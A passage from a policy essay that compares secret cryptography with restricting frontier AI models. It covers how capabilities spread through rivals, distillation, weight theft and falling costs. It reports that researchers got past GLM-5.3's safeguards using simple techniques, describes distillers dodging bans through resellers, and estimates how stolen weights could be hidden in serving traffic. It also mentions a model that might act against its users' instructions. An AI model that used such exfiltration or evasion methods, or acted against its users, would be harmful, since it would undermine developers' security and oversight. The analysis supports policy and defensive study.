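IBM chose its tables so that no such prediction could be right more than a quarter of the time, and it arranged the cipher so that a difference in one table soon spread to others. The chances multiply, so a prediction that passes through ten tables is right at most about once in a million tries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published an attack on the full cipher that needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, or more than a million gigabytes. The target's machine would have had to encrypt all of them, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

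Outsiders rediscovered the method in stages. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988, the year Biham and Shamir began their work, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Secret research was therefore about 16 years ahead. The lead may have been longer, because Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first learned of the attack.

While the method was secret, other designers could not test their ciphers against it. Den Boer and Murphy both used these ideas to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Any agency that knew the method earlier could have done the same and read traffic encrypted with those versions.

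DES users were protected from an attack they had never heard of, but IBM's silence made many people suspect that the cipher contained a trap door for the government. Coppersmith wrote partly to refute that suspicion, and admitted to strong opinions about his own work. The cipher's tables support his account, since they resist the attack much better than randomly chosen ones would.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

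Until the 1970s, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, so armed forces had to deliver huge numbers of keys safely. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis describes how he and his colleagues at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way to encrypt messages without sharing a secret key beforehand.

Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that two people could not communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls. The recipient of a call would add noise to the line so that an eavesdropper could not make out the speech, then subtract the noise at their own end. The speaker needed no key because the recipient did the encrypting. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work similarly, with one number that anyone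 could use for encrypting and another, known only to the recipient, for decrypting. His proof relied on impossibly large tables, so it did not provide a usable cipher.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published number, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are hard to work out from their product. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977, and it became known as RSA.

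Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17.

1. Alice secretly picks 6. She raises 3 to the power of 6, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15.
2. Bob secretly picks 7. He does the same with his number and sends Alice 11.
3. Alice raises 11 to the power of 6, Bob raises 15 to the power of 7, and each again takes the remainder after dividing by 17. Both get 8, which they never sent.

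With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly work out the shared number. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this method in November 1976.

| Discovery | Secret record | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years or more |
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years and 5 months |
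| The RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper |

According to Ellis, Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down, so his lead was longer than the dates suggest. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) dates the idea to 1974.

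GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that it was one of six papers written between 1970 and 1987 that the agency published, and that Diffie accepted the claim. An American government profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, also acknowledges the earlier British work.

GCHQ did little with its lead. Schneier argues that it had the mathematics but never understood its importance. Soldiers mostly talk to people in their own chain of command, who can deliver keys in advance, whereas businesses constantly deal with strangers. Schneier says the British did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He also says they did not see their discovery as a solution to the problem of delivering keys, but Ellis's account contradicts this, since Ellis began with the armed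 forces' trouble managing keys. Schneier is right, though, that the military was slow to use the idea. Its first public-key device, the STU-III secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s, after academics had explored the subject at length.

### What the dated leads can and can't show

In each case, outsiders found the secret without a leak. Secrecy can stop people from copying an answer, but not from looking for it themselves. These outsiders knew much the same mathematics as the agencies, and computer networks gave them the same problem to solve.

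Open researchers were also faster once they had the basic idea. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's practical method, while academics took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. This is only one comparison, but it fits with how many people could work on each idea. Ellis could show his proof only to colleagues with clearances, and he writes that his own number theory was too weak to find a practical method. Any interested mathematician could read Diffie and Hellman's paper.

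The NSA tried to slow academic research. In the late 1970s, one of its employees unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group could break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that relying on secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

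These four leads are a biased sample. Historians can date a lead only if outsiders have caught up and the agency has then admitted to being first. If the NSA discovered something in 1985 that nobody else has found, the lead is now more than 40 years long and does not appear in any table. Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal such secrets only once they are sure that continued secrecy has no benefit. The NSA also would not let outsiders measure its abilities indirectly. In its 1981 history, it denied that it was breaking DES but refused to say whether it could, because either answer would help opponents judge their own codes.

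The agencies were not ahead in everything. Ellis concedes that GCHQ had not anticipated a family of public-key methods that Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, although these proved weak. Outsiders also published elliptic curve cryptography, a more efficient kind of public-key encryption, in 1985. The NSA later licensed 26 patents from the company Certicom so that industry could build elliptic curve cryptography into equipment for the government. The NSA may have discovered the idea earlier in secret, but it still needed the licence.

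### Keeping the public's ciphers weak

The government also limited the ciphers that the public could use. While helping IBM with DES, the NSA strengthened the lookup tables but tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The cipher therefore resisted sophisticated attacks, but anyone with enough computing power could break it by trying every key. According to the NSA's 1981 history, the agency knew of no faster attack and trusted DES enough to endorse it for some classified traffic. The NSA had never meant DES to meet the agency's highest standards.

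Companies faced a stricter limit on key length when they sold abroad. American law treated encryption as a munition, and from 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. The weak version was deliberately degraded, like civilian GPS under Selective Availability, but foreign customers could replace its cipher with a strong one written outside the United States.

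In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data with Skipjack, a strong NSA cipher whose design was secret. The chip would have given the public much stronger encryption than DES. But the government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could have obtained both halves and decrypted the communications.

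Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected that Clipper would make mass surveillance easier. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in it. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the block. A user could try up to 65,536 fake blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, and then use the strong cipher without letting investigators decrypt the messages. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

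### Why a fixed key gets weaker

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of all possible keys. The table shows how long it would take to try every key of various lengths at the same speed.

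| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit) | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits (the NSA's preference for DES) | 280 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits (the original proposal) | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 10<sup>20</sup> years |

A fixed key length offers less protection every year because computing gets cheaper. If the cost of testing a key halves every 18 months, an attacker with a fixed budget can search twice as many keys after each halving, so the cipher in effect loses one bit. At that rate, the cost would have halved 14 times between 1977 and 1998, and breaking a 56-bit key in 1998 would have cost no more than breaking a 42-bit key in 1977.

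Without a legal limit on key length, users could easily have kept ahead of attackers, because adding a bit to the key doubles the attacker's work but takes the user almost no extra computation. The gap between the public's ciphers and the government's therefore depended on rules rather than on the computation that better encryption required.

### The export limits fall

The rules became harder to defend as the internet spread. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to show how odd it was to treat code as a weapon. American companies complained that the rules made them sell inferior products, and online shopping needed encryption that criminals could not break.

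In 1996 a federal court in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had wanted to publish a cipher. The State Department had told him he would have to register as an arms dealer. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The same year, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. In January 2000 his administration removed most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

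The weak versions left users vulnerable long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using short export-grade public keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. The users at risk included Americans, whose encryption the export limits were never meant to weaken.

### The government starts buying the public version

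The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) replaced DES in 2001. The government chose it through an open competition, in which cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the entries. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner. The NSA soon approved AES for classified information, with 128-bit keys for secret data and at least 192-bit keys for top secret data.

In 2005 the NSA announced Suite B, which combined AES with published methods for exchanging keys, signing messages and checking that nobody has altered them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act Allegations* (2011) called this a "radical change" for an agency that had traditionally built its own equipment around classified algorithms. NSA managers told the inspectors that commercial products had caught up with the government's.

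Public algorithms also had practical advantages. American forces needed to exchange secrets with temporary allies, and federal agencies needed to share intelligence with state and local emergency services. Two people can communicate securely only if their equipment uses the same cipher, and the NSA could not give secret algorithms to everyone the government might need to talk to. Equipment without classified parts was also easier to distribute, because staff didn't have to guard and account for it as strictly.

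During a military exercise in Europe in 1974, American counter-intelligence teams tried to obtain the army's radios and encryption equipment. They got dozens of radios, some along with the jeeps carrying them, but gained substantial access to only one encryption device because soldiers guarded the classified equipment much more carefully. That care takes time and people, which is a burden when over a million Defense Department employees need secure communications.

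Some NSA staff opposed the move to commercial technology. In 2010 one employee complained that managers were pursuing "commercial interoperability at all costs". The agency had dropped one published method of exchanging keys from Suite B in favour of another, and the employee said this replaced the strongest method it had ever fielded with the weakest. The inspectors did not substantiate the complaint, but they checked whether managers had followed the proper process and did not assess the strength of the algorithms. The transition was also slow. Six years after the announcement, the NSA had certified only one device that used parts of Suite B, a tactical radio.

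The NSA now lets agencies protect classified data with ordinary commercial products. Its programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, requires two independent layers of encryption. For example, a laptop might send data through one encrypted tunnel inside another, using products from different manufacturers. If each product had a 1 in 100 chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000. The NSA requires different manufacturers because products that share code might also share a flaw.

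These systems can protect data up to top secret, and the NSA says agencies can field them "in months, not years". NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that the agency's policy is to consider them first, and that government-built equipment is still available for needs that nothing else can meet. NSA's promotional fact sheet, *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)*, quotes US Southern Command as expecting to save $2.6 million over its five-year plan and to turn in or reuse $1 million worth of Type 1 devices. Both sums are small by military standards.

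The newest ciphers follow the same pattern. Future quantum computers could break today's public-key methods, so the NSA has chosen replacements. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists them, and every one is a published civilian standard. By default, new equipment for national security systems must use them from 2027. The two tiers therefore now use largely the same algorithms, although the NSA has never released Suite A. It also still has to review and certify any product that protects classified information.

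### How far AI resembles cryptography

A cipher is easier to reproduce than an AI model. A competent programmer could read the RSA paper and write a working version the same day, so a secret lead in cryptography could end as soon as someone published the method. A developer that rediscovers a secret training method still needs tens of thousands of chips and months of training to build a model. Governments can restrict chips and detect large computing centres, which gives them more control over AI than they had over ciphers.

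The methods themselves are as hard to contain as ciphers were. Researchers publish them, and staff remember them when they move to a competitor. Several companies are also working on the same problems with similar tools, as GCHQ and academics did in the 1970s, but with far more people. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method and the weights of a comparable model. The rediscovery may not have been fully independent, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. Still, the short gap suggests that cryptography's leads of 3 to 16 years are a poor guide to how long a training method will stay secret.

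One of the main reasons the government adopted commercial cryptography was that two people need the same cipher to exchange encrypted messages. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because an intelligence agency can use a secret model while everyone else uses a different one. The other reasons do apply. Commercial products are cheaper, arrive sooner and improve faster than those the government builds for itself. That favours buying models from companies, as the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to do in June 2026, but the government could still buy a stronger version than the public can.

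Secrecy also makes a system harder to check. Thousands of people tried to break AES before the government trusted it with top secret data, and anyone can still try. Only people with clearances could test a classified model, so its flaws, including any tendency to act against its users' instructions, might stay hidden longer.

A capped public AI model could provide less protection over time, as the 56-bit key did. If companies defend their networks with a public model held at a fixed level while attackers' tools keep improving, the model will protect them less each year, and they could not fix this as easily as by lengthening a key.

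DES suggests a way to reduce that harm, since the NSA and IBM protected the public from differential cryptanalysis without revealing the technique. An agency with a restricted model could similarly use it to find flaws in common software and send fixes to the developers, without releasing the model or explaining how it found the flaws. But a software fix reveals more than the DES tables did, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Users would also have to trust unexplained changes from an intelligence agency, which many people were unwilling to do with DES.

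## How a secret capability reaches others: rivals, copying, theft and falling costs

GCHQ's discoveries stayed secret until outsiders made them independently. A restricted AI model's abilities could spread in more ways. A rival company could train an equally strong model, perhaps using answers copied from the public version. A spy could steal the weights or the training methods. People without much money could wait for the same ability to become cheap. Classification would slow some of these routes much more than others.

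### Rival developers

Outsiders can measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale, but not how far rivals trail a secret model. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, and an American secrecy order would not apply to those companies.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in general ability on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model on sale that had scored at least as well on an index built from many tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

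The gap in hacking was longer. On 16 October the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by Barry and a colleague. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

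Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in the summer and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

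### Why the general gap is shorter than the hacking gap

Part of the difference comes from when the researchers measured the lag. An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day its weights come out and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in early November and 93 days behind a month later. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, about seven weeks before Epoch AI's comparison. The lags at release were therefore about two months in general ability and five months in hacking.

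The rest probably reflects what each company trained its model to do. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, released in July, ranked third on a widely used general index, according to the newsletter Interconnects. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI's comparison, so the hacking gap may have changed.

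The measured lag of open models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training text. A government with a classified test would therefore probably see a larger gap than the public rankings show.

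Open models' lag in general ability shows no steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can finish. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another set of scores and finds that the lag varied between 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

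All these figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the time between a capability first existing and appearing in an open-weight model is longer than any of these figures.

### Would secrecy slow rivals?

The closest thing to a test of how such a capability spreads is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores broadly support their findings. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview and well above any model on sale at the start of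 the year.

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept a similar ability from the public for about five months. Z.ai did not need access to the model to develop that ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools too.

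Rivals would learn less from a classified model than from Mythos, whose capabilities Anthropic published. That may not matter much when they are all already trying to build the same thing. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to doing more of what was known to work, with more data and better training environments, rather than to a new idea.

Uren (2026) concluded as early as June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That is right if the aim is to keep the ability from criminals or foreign states permanently, but a government that wanted only a few months' head start would have got it.

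### Copying through the public model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the copy can learn the method as well as the solution. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

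Distillation can take little data. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1, the reasoning model described earlier, by training an existing open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The open-weight model's original training had already covered most of the mathematics, and the examples trained it to apply that mathematics in longer reasoning. Distillation works less well when the copier's model is weak.

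Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

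By September Anthropic was accusing seven China-based companies of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a single Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026).

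Copying can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training on the model's answers takes longer.

Copiers are also hard to block. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so copiers there use resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. The developer sees only a normal customer, and the records are sold elsewhere.

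It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. The American agencies call copying the core of the companies' strategy, and Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its contribution. If the February exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the text used to train a large model. But s1 shows that a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a great deal, so the volume alone doesn't show how much copying contributed.

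### Why a weaker public model passes on less

A copier can learn only from the answers it receives. Fable 5's filter sent hacking questions to Opus 4.8, so as long as the filter worked, a copier could collect only the older model's answers to those questions.

But Anthropic found that the February copying campaigns mostly targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which the filters don't block. These skills are also most of what a model needs for hacking. A company could copy them from a degraded public model and then add hacking skill through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

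Withholding the strongest model leaves rivals less to copy, because the public model also lacks the newest general abilities. How much less depends on the release rule. If public releases lag by one year, rivals can always learn from a year-old model, and each release gives them a better one. If the public model's capability is capped at a fixed level, copying can bring a rival only up to that level, and the rival has to develop the rest itself. It could still overtake the public model, since further training can make a copy better than the model it learned from.

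Approved users of the restricted model could also copy it. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and an employee at any of them could save answers and pass them on. Classification would help a great deal if it limited the model to cleared staff on monitored computers, because distillation usually needs thousands of answers and someone would have to get them off those computers.

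### Stealing the weights

Distillation produces an approximate copy, but a thief who gets the weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could move the file in about 15 minutes.

Model weights have already leaked through people who were allowed to have them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. A year later an employee at an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

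*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. At the highest level, a company would keep very few copies of the weights on isolated networks, give almost nobody access to them, and strictly limit the data that can leave. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not reach that level without help from national security agencies.

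Serving paying customers makes nearly all of this harder. The company needs copies in many data centres, often on computers it doesn't own, and engineers who can repair and update them at any hour. It also has to send out a lot of data. If it sends customers 300 million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, that is 1.2 terabytes a day, slightly more than the weights of a model the size of Ergo. A thief who hid the weights in this traffic, increasing it by only 1%, would have the whole file in about three months.

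If the same model served 10,000 government employees who each asked 30 questions a day, its answers would total 1.2 gigabytes a day. A thief who copied the model out by adding 1% to that traffic would need about 250 years. Companies can also limit outgoing data, as Anthropic began doing in May 2025, but the limit must leave room for all their customers' answers.

### Moving a model onto an isolated network

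One existing example of an isolated copy is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. It installed o3 later that year, and Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network.

An isolated network stops attackers from reaching the weights over the internet. It also stops outsiders from distilling the model, because they can't send it questions. At Los Alamos, however, the purpose of isolating o3 was to protect the scientists' work. OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the same time and kept the weights on its own servers, so a spy could have tried to steal them there. For the isolation to protect the model, OpenAI would have had to move or delete every other copy, including those its researchers used to build its next model.

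Isolation also makes a model harder to keep up to date, because staff have to bring in and check each new version, and companies release a stronger model every few months.

Insiders can still steal secrets. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's secret hacking tools from a network with no internet connection, and WikiLeaks published them the next year. A CIA task force could not tell how much he had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is about thirty times the size of Ergo's weights. The task force admitted that if he had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the agency might never have known about the theft.

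That case bears on whether secrecy can keep the weights from China, a point on which Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. disagree. Isolation would defeat most outside attacks, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but the remaining risk comes from people with access, and a government programme has those too. Still, a classified network would slow theft of the weights more than it would slow the other routes.

### Stealing the methods

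Training methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember the main idea behind a new technique and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon. Written records are also easy to move. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing centres. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into a note-taking program, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

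A thief who steals only the training method still has to get the chips, spend months training and solve problems that the documents don't cover. Classification would reduce the number of people who know the method and make it a crime to pass it on. It would do little about the researchers who already know it, and stealing the method may not save a rival much time if the rival was a few months from finding it.

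### Falling costs

Even without copying or theft, a capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, because developers found more efficient methods. If that continued, a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would take $500 million eight months later, $125 million after two years and about $16 million after four. Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and the estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the cost of hacking ability might fall at a different rate.

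AISI's 2026 tests show how fast the price of using a model can fall. The table covers hacking tasks that both models in each pair solved every time.

| Older closed model | Cost per task | Newer open-weight model | Cost per task | Time between releases | Price drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months | 45 times |
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months | 2.5 times |

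The huge difference between the pairs is a reason for caution. These are advertised prices, which depend on each company's profit margin and how much computing its model uses. The tasks were also easy for both models. On the simulated company network, where a full run cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, the cheaper model did not get nearly as far.

AI can already build serious attacks for little money. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser become public before most users receive them. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

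Models that run on ordinary hardware take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The strongest open-weight models are far too big for that. Even at half a byte per weight, Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes, while the best home graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory. Running it today requires renting or buying a server with many chips, which a criminal group or a small company can afford.

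Secrecy has no effect on the price of chips, but it could slow the other advances that reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. Developers learn efficient methods from each other's publications and often make small models by distilling large ones. If the strongest models stayed secret, developers without access to them would have to distill weaker ones.

### Withholding and chip controls together

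A supporter of a two-tier regime could answer that these routes depend on one another. Rivals keep up partly by copying public models, so withholding models would leave them to do their own research, and restrictions on chip exports would slow that research. Anthropic makes the second half of this argument, saying that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, so export controls limit copying as well as training.

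There is some evidence of copying. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A company with so much less computing would normally be more than three months behind, and copying is one explanation for the small gap. The longer lag in hacking is also consistent with copying, since American companies block most hacking answers and rivals would have had to develop that skill themselves. But Moonshot may have cared less about hacking than about programming.

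Besides chips, efficient methods and the decision to put in the effort evidently matter a lot. Amazon has no trouble getting chips, yet its best open-weight model was three months behind Moonshot's.

Mythos Preview is only a partial test of withholding, because the public could still buy models that were nearly as good. GPT-5.5 came out the same month and scored three points lower on Epoch AI's hacking index. It had safeguards, but rivals could still learn general skills from it. Holding back every model at that level would probably slow rivals by more than five months, but nobody has tried it, so how much more is unknown.

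Closing the other routes would also make theft more attractive. A foreign government that can pay to use a model three months behind the frontier has little reason to risk its best spies to steal the weights. If the public model were two years behind, stealing the restricted one could save that government two years of work. Chip controls would limit how many copies it could run at once, but a hacking unit might not need many.

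| Route | What moves | Measured speed | What secrecy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' own development | Nothing, or only the knowledge that it can be done | About 2 months in general ability and 5 in hacking, from a closed model's release to open weights of similar strength | Little, since it does not bind foreign companies |
| Distillation | Answers, and the skills a copy can learn from them | Copying of a new model began within 24 hours; training takes longer | Nearly stops copying of the restricted model, but not of the public one |
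| Theft of weights | The whole model | About 15 minutes over a fast line; LLaMA leaked in about a week | Helps most, if every copy is on an isolated network; insiders remain a risk |
| Theft of methods | Documents and what people remember | Ding allegedly copied files for about a year; a rival then needs months of training | Some help, by reducing how many people know |
| Falling costs | Nothing | Computing for a fixed level halved about every 8 months; home computers matched the frontier within a year | None on chip prices, some on the spread of efficient methods |

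## How long a gap could last: a calculation and the argument for a lasting lead

In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models on sale by about three months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. How long a government could keep a gap open against their developers depends partly on what it wants from the gap. It might want the public model to stay a fixed number of months behind the restricted one, or the restricted model to stay a fixed number of times as capable as the public one. Or it might only want to win some contest, such as repairing software flaws before attackers find them. One policy can achieve all three while AI improves at a steady pace, but not when progress speeds up.

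### What a lag is worth in ability

METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon has a better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a worse than even chance on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

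*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, if the public model trails by L months, the restricted model's horizon is 2<sup>L/3.6</sup> times as long. The table compares this pace with a doubling every seven months, the rate METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, and with a hypothetical pace twice as fast as today's.

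| Lag | Ratio if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 102 |

At today's pace, if the restricted model had a horizon of 27 hours, a public model three months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one a year behind would have a horizon of less than 3 hours. If progress were twice as fast, a three-month lag would shorten the public model's horizon as much as a six-month lag does now.

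Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, public models that lag by three months would be about 3.5 points behind, those that lag by six months 7 points, and those that lag by a year 14 points. If progress were twice as fast, each gap would double.

These are averages, but scores jump when companies release new models. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Fable 5.1 scored 166. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored 174, as they and Bogaart reported in November. A rule that kept the public on Fable 5.1 would have left it 8 points behind, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate.

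### How firm the ratio is

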